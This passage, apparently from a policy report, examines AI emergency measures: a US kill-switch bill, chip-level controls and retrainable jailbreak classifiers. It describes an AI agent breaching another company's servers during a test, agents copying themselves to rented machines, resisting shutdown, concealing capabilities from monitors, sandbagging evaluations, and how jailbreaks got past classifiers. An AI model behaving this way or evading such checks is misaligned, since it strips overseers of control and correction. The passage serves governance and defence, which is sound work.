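- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
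- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

The second trigger is broader than anything in California's reporting law and, like the European one, applies regardless of cause. It could cover the payment agents if the losses reached $100 million. The third and fourth could apply before anyone was hurt, but they might be too broad. Agents often pursue goals in ways their operators didn't intend, so officials would have to decide which cases were serious.

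An order must be proportionate. When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a phrase that closely follows O'Brien and colleagues' work. The measures would range from slowing the service or removing one capability to a full shutdown, and could include moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version. The secretary would also have to consider whether these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

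A company that received an order would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating records, tell users where possible, and confirm that it had complied, which inspectors would then check. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

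Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill had at least 11 cosponsors by October 5, two of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. By November 26 it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended. Otherwise it lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

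### The incidents behind the bill

The sponsors justified the bill by citing the OpenAI agent's breach of Hugging Face in July and the suspension of Fable 5. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) announced that the bill would address the problems both events had caused. It isn't clear that the emergency power would have applied to either.

On a plain reading, the bill may not cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. The breach began during OpenAI's internal test of the agent's hacking ability, and the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). The bill also applies to companies that make the system available to others, and OpenAI hadn't released the model it was testing.

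However, the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that has broken into another company's servers is no longer in one. A court might accept that the exemption ended when the agent got out. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the test was still running. The secretary's yearly revisions wouldn't settle this, because they cover the definitions of companies and systems but not of an incident.

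The sponsors presumably wanted the exemption to protect developers who provoke bad behaviour on purpose to study it, since without one a company might have to report every successful test. But the present wording would give the government no clear power over some of the earliest and most useful warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after their agents' breaches in 2026, but they did so voluntarily. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that ends the exemption once a test affects anyone outside the test.

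Under this bill, the government might still have needed export controls to stop Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had found a weakness, but nobody had reported deaths or large losses. The model had done what its users asked and hadn't pursued a goal of its own. An official might argue that it had acted against Anthropic's instructions in a high-stakes setting, which the bill lists as an example of losing control. But the emergency power requires an incident to have occurred already, and a jailbreak that researchers report before any criminal uses it is a warning of one.

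A second bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, covers oversight of frontier AI more generally. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A summary that Trahan released on November 19 would instead keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one, though the bill's text hadn't changed by November 26. Lieu accepts that federal rules can override weaker state laws but rejects a federal ceiling on stronger ones. A kill-switch law gives one federal official more power to contain an emergency, but a federal ceiling could prevent a state from requiring the reports that would reveal it.

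### Who should decide

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who makes the decision, what the switch turns off, and when using it is justified. H.R. 9917 gives the decision to the secretary of homeland security, who must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill is less specific about what is turned off and when, since the secretary chooses the measure and decides whether an incident has occurred.

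The secretary also hears the first appeal. A company that thought an order was political or mistaken would have to ask the same official to withdraw it, then go to court while its product stayed offline. The bill requires a report to Congress on every order, but it sets no deadline for the report and no limit on how long a shutdown may last. A judge could eventually overturn a bad order, but a developer might already have lost many of its customers after a few weeks without its main product.

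Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the power would be useful. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he said officials were very unlikely to be able to use it quickly against a cyber intrusion, and more likely to use it wrongly. He also expected companies to do only what the law required, when they might otherwise compete on safety. He described the Hugging Face agent as a system that had done what it was told to do.

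He is partly right about speed. An intrusion may be over within hours, and before acting the secretary must establish what happened and consult two other officials. But the bill would also require developers to maintain the ability to stop their own models, which they could do without waiting for an order. That requirement may be more useful than the emergency power. His worry about a minimum standard applies to all safety rules, and is a better argument for raising the standard over time than for having none.

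Supporters reply that the government already has the power to stop a model, but that the power is poorly suited to the task. Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5. A dedicated law would at least set out triggers, gradual measures and a route of appeal. Anthropic said the standard behind the June order would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). It later called for a durable and transparent process in law. This is probably the supporters' best argument, but the bill wouldn't repeal export controls, so a future administration that disliked the new law's limits could use those controls instead.

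Shutdowns also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Customers may have built a model into hospital scheduling or fraud detection, and in some industries its sudden loss could lead to deaths. The bill's supporters point to the graduated measures in response, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares a kill switch to the brakes that let people drive fast. The comparison holds only if customers have an alternative to the model. A rule can require developers to offer an earlier version, but a hospital that has dismissed the staff who did the work by hand can't quickly rehire them.

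### Copies that nobody can recall

O'Brien and colleagues limited their framework to models that developers control access to, because restrictions on open-weight models are largely unenforceable. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page and ask other websites to do the same, and hosting companies can stop running the model for customers. These steps may reduce casual misuse, but they won't affect the copy that the hospital attackers already have.

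Publishing weights is therefore one of the few decisions in AI that a developer can't reverse. A company can keep a new model closed for its first few months, giving users time to discover what it can do, and still publish the weights later.

Stolen weights raise the same problem, and the developer may not know about the theft. Withdrawing the official model would cut off customers and leave the thief as one of the few people still able to use the model. The developer may still need to withdraw it, for example if the thief is using the copy to find weaknesses in systems that rely on the official version. But responders would have to concentrate on finding the copy and protecting its likely targets.

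If an agent has copied itself to rented machines, shutting down the original may not even slow the copy. H.R. 9917 lists unauthorised access to a system's own weights as a trigger, so the government could issue an order in such a case. But the order would go to the company responsible for the model, and the copy would be running on somebody else's computers. Investigators would have to trace the machines and persuade each cloud provider to turn them off, possibly in several countries. Controls built into the chips might reach copies that the developer can't. Otherwise the best time to act is before the copy leaves, which is why O'Brien and colleagues suggest automating the response to an attempt to remove weights.

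### How long withdrawal keeps an ability scarce

Even a perfect withdrawal is temporary, because open-weight models eventually catch up. A rough estimate of the time it buys is

time bought ≈ open-model lag − time since the closed model's release

where the lag is how long open-weight models take to match a closed one. For hacking, AISI's figures put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

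| When the developer withdraws the closed model | Time bought with a 4–7 month lag | Time bought with a 6–10 month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Within days of release | About 4–7 months | About 6–10 months |
| After 3 months | About 1–4 months | About 3–7 months |
| After 6 months | At most about 1 month | Up to about 4 months |

Withdrawing a model early is much more useful than withdrawing it late, because each month of delay uses up a month of the lag. A slow diagnosis has the same effect if the developer waits for it. If investigators need twelve weeks to explain what a model did, as AISI did after its July incident, most of a four-month lag will have gone.

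The estimate assumes that no other closed model offers the same ability. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic said that eight other models could reproduce the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from the same Chinese series as the open-weight Kimi K3. On that evidence, withdrawing Fable 5 gained no time against the technique in Amazon's report, though it may have gained some against more advanced abilities that nobody had yet unlocked. Withdrawing a model also gains no time against someone who has stolen it, however long the general lag.

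The estimate could also be too low, since open-weight models might take much longer to match an unusually large jump in capability such as Claude Mythos Preview's.

Four to seven months is long enough to build some defences but not others. Anthropic trained its new classifier in under three weeks, and software companies can often repair a known flaw in that time. AISI needed five months to build its hardest cyber range. A hospital may need years to replace old equipment that runs on unmaintained software, so it would still be about as vulnerable as before by the time criminals could download a model as capable as the one the developer had withdrawn.

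## Controls built into AI chips and data centres

A developer can't withdraw a copy of its model that runs on somebody else's computers, but every copy needs computers to run on. The most advanced models need specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and the US company Nvidia is the leading supplier. If chip makers built controls into those chips, responders might be able to stop a dangerous model without knowing who made it or what it was doing.

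Training takes the most chips. A single chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 8,000 years to train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's and New York's reporting laws. A developer with 30,000 of these chips could finish in about three months, but a project that large is hard to hide, whatever the model is for.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, fills about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, which six chips with 192 gigabytes each could hold. Hardware controls are therefore better suited to stopping someone from training a new frontier model than to stopping criminals from running one they have already downloaded.

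### Four mechanisms and one design

Researchers and legislators have mainly discussed four kinds of control.

| Mechanism | What stays fixed | What an update could change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A secret key in each chip, and servers at known places | Where chips may operate and how often they report | In use on some Nvidia chips |
| Remote attestation (proof of what a chip is running) | The secret key, and circuits that record what the chip has loaded | The list of approved software or models | On sale for basic software checks; only proposed for checks on how someone trained a model |
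| Limits on connecting chips | The hardware that manages links between chips | How many chips may work together, unless the limit is wired in | Proposed |
| Expiring licences | A lock that stops a chip without a valid licence | Who gets a licence, for what work and for how long | Proposed |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, describes a design that could support all four. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor placed between the chip and the outside world. The second processor could read everything going in and out, produce signed statements about it, and block work that broke the rules. Engineers could change the rules with a software update, without changing the hardware.

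This is still a proposal, but it looks more like a vaccine platform than most of the other candidates do. The enclosure and processor correspond to the lipid particle, and the rules correspond to the genetic sequence. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early versions to be less secure and support only simpler rules. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in 2024 that leading chips already contained much of the technology that such controls need.

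### Locating a chip

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance in km ≈ 200 × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. An operator can slow a reply down but can't make the signal travel faster, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but not nearer. (Radio signals cover about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious server would allow for 1,500 km.)

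If the server is in Singapore, a chip in southern China, roughly 2,000 km away, would need at least 20 milliseconds to reply through fibre, so a 10-millisecond reply rules out that location. A 30-millisecond reply proves very little, since the chip could be in China or on a congested network in Singapore. Servers in several places can narrow the area down. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites a former engineer, Tim Fist, who said the method could identify a chip's country. That may be enough to catch a smuggler, but investigators looking for a runaway agent need to know which building the chip is in.

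Nvidia's location software works in a similar way. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, it uses signal delays instead of GPS and relies on security features already in the chips. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as part of Fleet Intelligence, an optional service that monitors the condition of customers' chips. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracked its own AI chips with something similar (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

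On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made the software compulsory for newer cloud companies outside the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that it covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia would also inspect equipment in person, but that the company hadn't disclosed any penalties for refusing. Those GPUs are a small share of the chips in circulation. For comparison, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US government had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone by May 2026, although none had shipped by then.

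A chip can report its location only when it is switched on and connected. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3 that computers containing his company's chips had been smuggled into China, usually somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer". He said equipment often sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone set it up. Nvidia tried to inspect shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and stopped selling to it after getting the impression that Megaspeed didn't want every box checked (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). Huang said Nvidia hadn't found proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed says it obeys export law.

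Chips still in their boxes matter less in an emergency than in a smuggling case, because they aren't running anything. A bigger problem is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Chinese companies have rented restricted chips in other countries' data centres, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to limit this (Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*). The agent that copied itself to rented machines would probably be running in an ordinary data centre, on chips that were where they were supposed to be.

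### Checking what a chip is running

Remote attestation could help find that agent. When a computer starts up, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software it loads, signs the fingerprint with its secret key and sends it to a checker. The checker compares it with a list of fingerprints. Changing even one character of the software produces a completely different fingerprint, so altered software will not match the list.

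Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this as part of confidential computing, a set of features that also encrypts data while the chip processes it. Petrie and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the GPU versions couldn't yet handle jobs spread over several GPUs, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. This was a serious gap because large models need many GPUs.

If the fingerprints covered a model's weights as well as ordinary software, responders could use them to find every data centre running the faulty version of the payment model, and could add that version to a list of banned models within hours. But the hospital attackers could evade the same list by changing a single weight, which would give their copy a new fingerprint and leave its abilities intact. A list of approved models would catch the altered copy, but somebody would have to approve every model,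 even one for a student's class project, before anyone could run it.

Petrie and colleagues suggest checking a model's properties instead. Without revealing the model's weights, the second processor could certify that a developer had used less than a certain amount of computing power to train it, or that it scored below a certain level on a test of dangerous abilities. The processor could also stop a training run if the model's score rose above that level. After an unforeseen emergency, engineers could write a new test and send it to every chip.

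As with AISI's evaluations, the new test would depend on people first working out what to test for. A developer could also train its model to do badly on the test, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this "a very difficult open problem". AISI's auditors had trouble spotting models trained this way even with a week or more to examine them, so an automatic check inside a chip would probably do no better.

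### Limiting how many chips can work together

During training, chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data, so 30,000 isolated chips can't do the work of 30,000 connected ones. A chip maker could use this by letting each chip communicate at full speed with only a small, fixed group of others. RAND researchers proposed a version of this, called a "fixed set", in 2024. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers repurposing the part of a computer that handles its network traffic.

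A limit like this could stop someone from building a large training centre out of smuggled chips, even if nobody knew what they planned to train. But with a limit of eight chips, they could still run the trillion-weight model described above, so the limit would do little against the hospital attackers or a runaway agent, neither of which needs to train anything new. It would also become less effective if developers learned to train large models well over slow connections.

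If chip makers wired the limit into the chip, it would be harder to evade, but nobody could tighten it in an emergency. They could instead allow updates to change the limit, but then an attacker who forged an update could remove it.

### Licences that expire

Of the four mechanisms, only an expiring licence could stop a chip whose operator refuses to cooperate. Under Petrie and colleagues' design, the second processor could require a software update every three months, for example, and block the AI chip if the update didn't arrive. An authority could then stop a group of chips by withholding the next update. This would work even if the operator disconnected the chips from the internet, which would block a shutdown command.

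The drawback of this is delay. If licences last three months and their expiry dates are evenly spread, the average chip will keep working for about 45 days after the authority decides to stop it, and some will keep working for nearly 90. That would give a runaway agent weeks to move elsewhere. A cooperative cloud company could turn off the same machines within minutes.

Shorter licences would reduce the delay. With one-week licences, an average chip would stop in three or four days. Petrie and colleagues' design lets the authority change the interval, but a chip would receive the new interval only with its next update, and an operator hiding something would put that update off until the last day. The authority would therefore need to set short licences before an emergency. But if every licence lasted one day, a fault at the licensing office could stop AI services around the world by the following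 day.

Withholding a licence also stops any legitimate work on the chip. A runaway agent might share a data centre with a bank's fraud detection and a hospital's scheduling. Petrie and colleagues' design could in principle restrict a licence to certain kinds of work, such as jobs below a limit on computing power, but a limit high enough for ordinary customers might also be high enough for the agent.

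### Waiting for new chips

Even if chip makers perfected all four mechanisms tomorrow, most would reach the world's data centres only as operators bought new chips. Suppose total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, every new chip has the controls, and operators keep all their old chips. The share of capacity with controls after t years is then

share = 1 − 1 ÷ 2.5^t

After one year the total is 2.5 times today's, so 60% of it is new (1.5 out of 2.5). The last column of the table shows what happens if chip makers start a year later.

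| Years from now | Share with controls if chip makers start now | Share with controls if they start in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 84% | 60% |
| 3 | 94% | 84% |

Reaching 84% in two years would be fast for any safety measure. If computing power grew only 1.5-fold a year, the share would be 56% by then.

But the percentages overstate how effective the controls would be. All of today's chips would lack the controls until they wore out or their owners replaced them, and their combined capacity was enough to train every current frontier model. If chip makers started adding the controls a year later, the capacity without them would be 2.5 times today's total. Anyone who wanted to avoid the controls would look for older chips, which would probably become more valuable.

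The calculation also assumes that every new chip in the world has the controls. A US law on exports wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States or chips that Chinese companies design and make. Software such as Fleet Intelligence can cover some older chips, but only if their owners install it, and responders could phone owners that cooperative in an emergency anyway.

### The Chip Security Act

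The main US bill on hardware controls would require much less than Petrie and colleagues' design would do. The Chip Security Act, which eight members of the House of Representatives introduced on May 15, 2025, would require chip companies to verify the location of the AI chips they export (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)). Its purpose is to stop smuggling to China, not to prepare for AI emergencies.

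Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor who used to design chips, told Reuters before the bill appeared that he also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up (Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*), but the bill left this out. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, says that the draft avoided mandatory kill switches and that it prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and left other measures, such as slowing a chip down, for a later study.

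Later versions weakened the tracking requirement too. In August 2025, the House Rules Committee (2025) published text calling for a mechanism "that permits location verification". The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version's requirement for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", which periodic visits to a data centre could satisfy. The Commerce Department would choose the method and have up to a year to impose it.

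Press accounts of that version differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, drawing on a congressional press release, described location verification as part of the bill. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), which reported the 42–0 vote, said the bill didn't force companies to add tracking technology or remote shutdown. The wording Rehman quotes fits the Korean report better, since it allows but doesn't oblige the Commerce Department to require electronic tracking. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly argues that inspections should be random, because an operator who knows the date can move the chips beforehand.

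The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia didn't comment on his account. On November 30, Nvidia decided to make location software compulsory for some customers, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that prototypes also work on Nvidia's older H100 chips.

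Cost doesn't seem to be a strong objection either. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September 2026 that having chips signal their location was the cheapest way to comply. Somebody would still have to act on the signals, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the US export-control agency's resources as extremely constrained.

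Congress almost always passes the annual defence bill, and by November the Senate had included the bill in its version (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). The dispute over Nvidia and Megaspeed had increased support in both parties. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass at up to 65%. On December 3 the Chip Security Act was still before Congress.

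If the bill passes, the government will know more about where exported chips are, but the law won't let anyone turn them off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. That bill would be much more relevant to AI emergencies, and opponents would have stronger grounds for objecting to it.

### Security holes

A control that can stop chips would also attract attackers. Someone who broke into the licensing office's systems could block renewals and, as licences expired, shut down data centres that hospitals and power companies rely on. An attacker who stole the key that signs licences could forge them for chips the authority wanted to stop. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches in chips would help hackers. When it announced its location software, Fleet Intelligence, that December, it repeated that its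 GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors" (PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*). The company presents Fleet Intelligence as consistent with this because it is software that the customer installs.

Nvidia's argument is strong against licences and remote shutdown but much weaker against location checks. Someone who hacked a location check might learn where chips were or make them appear to be elsewhere, but couldn't use it to turn the chips off. Petrie and colleagues also separate the part of their design that responds to tampering from the part that connects to the network. If someone opened the enclosure, the chip would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable itself, but nobody could trigger this remotely.

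Physical attacks are a harder problem. A smuggler can keep the chip for years and take it to a laboratory. If he extracts its secret key, he can put a small computer near the location server to answer on the chip's behalf while the chip is used in another country. Petrie and colleagues want an enclosure that could withstand even a government's attempts to open it. Until engineers build and test one, responders can't rely on the controls against their most capable opponents.

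### Foreign distrust

Chips with American controls would be harder to sell abroad. Industry executives expect compulsory tracking to discourage export deals, and trade groups say that Chinese competitors would gain customers (Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*). They have a commercial interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips had location tracking and remote shutdown (Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied the claims. A real shutdown feature would presumably cause more trouble than a suspected one.

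If foreign buyers switched to chips without controls, emergency response would suffer as well as sales, because the controls would reach a smaller share of the world's computing power. The 84% in the earlier calculation would then be too high.

Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design so that any country can inspect it, and letting a group of states decide together on changes to the rules. Publishing the design might reassure a government that fears a secret backdoor, but buyers would also need proof that the chips they received matched it, which means monitoring the supply chain to every country's satisfaction. Requiring approval from both Washington and Beijing may make the rules more trustworthy than requiring only Washington's, but it would also make them hard to change within days of an unforeseen emergency.

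### Abuse by those in charge

Whoever issues licences could use them for purposes unrelated to safety. A government could withhold them from a company that criticised it, or from an ally during a trade dispute. The US order that barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 depended on Anthropic to enforce it. With licences in the chips, a government could enforce a similar order on computers in other countries, including computers running models that no American company controls.

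Designers can limit this power. Petrie and colleagues suggest guaranteeing some uses so that no later update could remove them. A hospital could then keep running an approved scheduling system even if its government were in a dispute with the licensing authority. But the guarantee would also keep that system running if it unexpectedly turned out to be dangerous, so each permanent exemption makes the control less general. A better compromise might be to let an authority suspend chips for a few days on its own and require a court or a second country to approve anything longer.

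### Algorithms that need less computing power

Researchers keep finding ways to train and run models with fewer operations. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A developer could then train it without reaching a limit set at today's level.

The same progress makes older chips more useful. In the installation example, today's chips are the only ones outside the controls, and their share of the world's chips falls from 100% to 16% in two years. But with threefold gains each year, their owners could do nine times as much with them by then.

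Regulators could lower the limit through an update, an advantage of programmable controls over fixed ones. To keep up with threefold gains, they would have to cut it by two-thirds every year. The limit would soon apply to universities and ordinary businesses, and officials would have many more projects to check.

Efficiency gains also help the companies with the most chips, so the most capable models will probably keep appearing first in the largest data centres. Petrie and colleagues accept that their design could govern only these frontier models. Controls on large training runs could therefore delay the first model able to break into hospital software on its own, giving hospitals time to fix the software. They would do much less to stop criminals from running a cheaper model with the same ability a few years later.

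## Safeguards that can be retrained for a new threat

Shutting down a model, or the chips it runs on, also stops everything useful the model does. To restore the service safely, a developer must first change its defences. One way is to train a classifier on examples of the new danger and place it between the model and its users. Of the six candidates, this is the most like a vaccine platform in technical terms, because the training process stays fixed and engineers change only the examples.

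### From three conversations to a working filter

Suppose the criminals who attacked the hospitals had used a closed model, and its developer found three of their conversations in its logs. Engineers could start from those examples, or they could write one rule describing what the model mustn't help with, such as breaking into hospital systems, and another describing similar requests it should still answer, such as how to repair a known flaw.

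A language model then turns this into training data. It writes thousands of harmful requests like the originals, and rephrases or translates them so that the classifier doesn't just learn the criminals' wording. It also writes harmless requests on the same subjects, because otherwise the classifier might learn to block every mention of a hospital.

Next, the engineers train a small language model or a probe to score how likely each conversation is to be harmful. The system blocks any conversation that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer attacks but refuses more harmless requests, so the engineers have to measure both errors on examples they kept out of training. Even a low rate of wrongful refusals matters, because nearly all requests are harmless. If a service handles 10 million harmless requests a day, wrongly refusing 0.38% of them means 38,000 refusals a day, and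 refusing 0.05% means 5,000.

The developer can first run the classifier on real traffic without acting on its results, to see what it would block. When the developer switches it on, it covers every customer at once, whereas many people had to wait for a COVID-19 vaccine in early 2021.

### Learning from one example of each attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this approach because attackers had publicly broken several promising defences within hours of their release. They measured how well a filter recovered after a few successful attacks, rather than trying to build one that nobody could get past. They took six known kinds of jailbreak, gave the defence a few examples of each, and had a language model attempt 1,000 imitations of each kind. They then compared five ways of using the examples and imitations.

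| Method | What changes after a new attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Engineers retrain a small language model that checks requests | Best on familiar attacks and on altered ones, with the smallest rise in wrongful refusals |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attack | Strong on familiar attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Similarity classifier | Engineers retrain a simple statistical model on numerical summaries of the requests | Much weaker on altered attacks than on familiar ones |
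| Examples in the prompt | The checking model sees the five most similar known attacks before it judges a request | Lost less on altered attacks than the two methods above, but did worse than retraining |
| Added instruction | A language model writes a text that the system attaches to requests to neutralise the attack | Sometimes better on altered attacks, but gained little from the imitations |

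Given one example of each kind of jailbreak, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds more than 240-fold, averaged over three protected models. Peng and colleagues also altered the attacks, as an attacker might once the old versions stopped working. The success rate of these unfamiliar variants fell more than 15-fold.

Both figures are impressive, but the difference between them matters a lot for general readiness. Of 1,000 attacks of each kind that would have succeeded before the retraining, about 4 of the familiar ones would still succeed, compared with about 64 of the altered ones. The protection extends beyond the examples but weakens quickly as attacks differ more from them. Even the altered attacks closely resembled ones the classifier had seen, and the experiment didn't include an entirely new kind of jailbreak. The retraining is therefore more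 like making a vaccine against a new coronavirus than making one against a virus from a family nobody has studied.

Most of the benefit came from the imitations. About 12% of all attacks succeeded after the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, and about 1.3% succeeded after they retrained it with the full set of imitations. This supports the comparison with a vaccine platform, because a developer can build and test the system that generates imitations long before knowing what the system will need to imitate.

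The benchmark measured adaptation by the number of examples used, not the time taken. It also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful attack afterwards. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response suits threats in which each failure does little harm. If a single answer could cause a disaster, retraining the classifier afterwards would be too late.

### Constitutional classifiers

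Anthropic's version of the process starts from written rules, so a developer can use it before anyone has recorded an example of an attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such set of rules, which the company calls a constitution, for chemical weapons. It forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway.

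The first prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets answers to nearly every dangerous question in a subject. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. No jailbreak they reported got answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. One seemed to, but only because a software error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. A developer that rushes out a new classifier in an emergency could easily make a similar mistake.

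The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. The researchers then wrote a new constitution for chemical weapons and trained smaller classifiers on it. In automated tests, these classifiers blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the model's own safety training blocked 14%. They increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7%.

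Replacing the constitution is much like replacing the sequence in a vaccine. But the prototype had already covered chemical weapons and the other three kinds, and the researchers improved the training method at the same time. Switching to a quite different danger, such as payment fraud, would have been a harder test of whether the method generalizes.

An imperfect filter can still be useful against a long project. In Sharma and colleagues' simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate that their most successful tester achieved. For a project with ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is

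0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. The model assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the next, which would be false for anyone with a universal jailbreak. It is also much less reassuring about the hospital attack, in which one answer revealing one software flaw might be enough.

Anthropic later reported that its bug-bounty programme had turned up one universal jailbreak for the first-generation classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some attacks worked because the system checked the request and the answer separately, and each looked harmless by itself. Their new classifier checks the two together.

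They also made the system much cheaper by checking conversations in two stages. A probe scores every conversation at almost no cost, because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed. It sends suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to a small language model trained as a classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

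The two parts work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The researchers ran the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it block anything, and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing required.

In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older one, or about a quarter of the old rate. However, a single success is consistent with a true rate from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, a range that includes the older system's 0.019. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

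### A classifier trained during an emergency

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how this works outside the laboratory. Before the model's release, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Anthropic said that many users found the safeguards too broad and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Amazon's researchers still found a narrower way past the safeguards.

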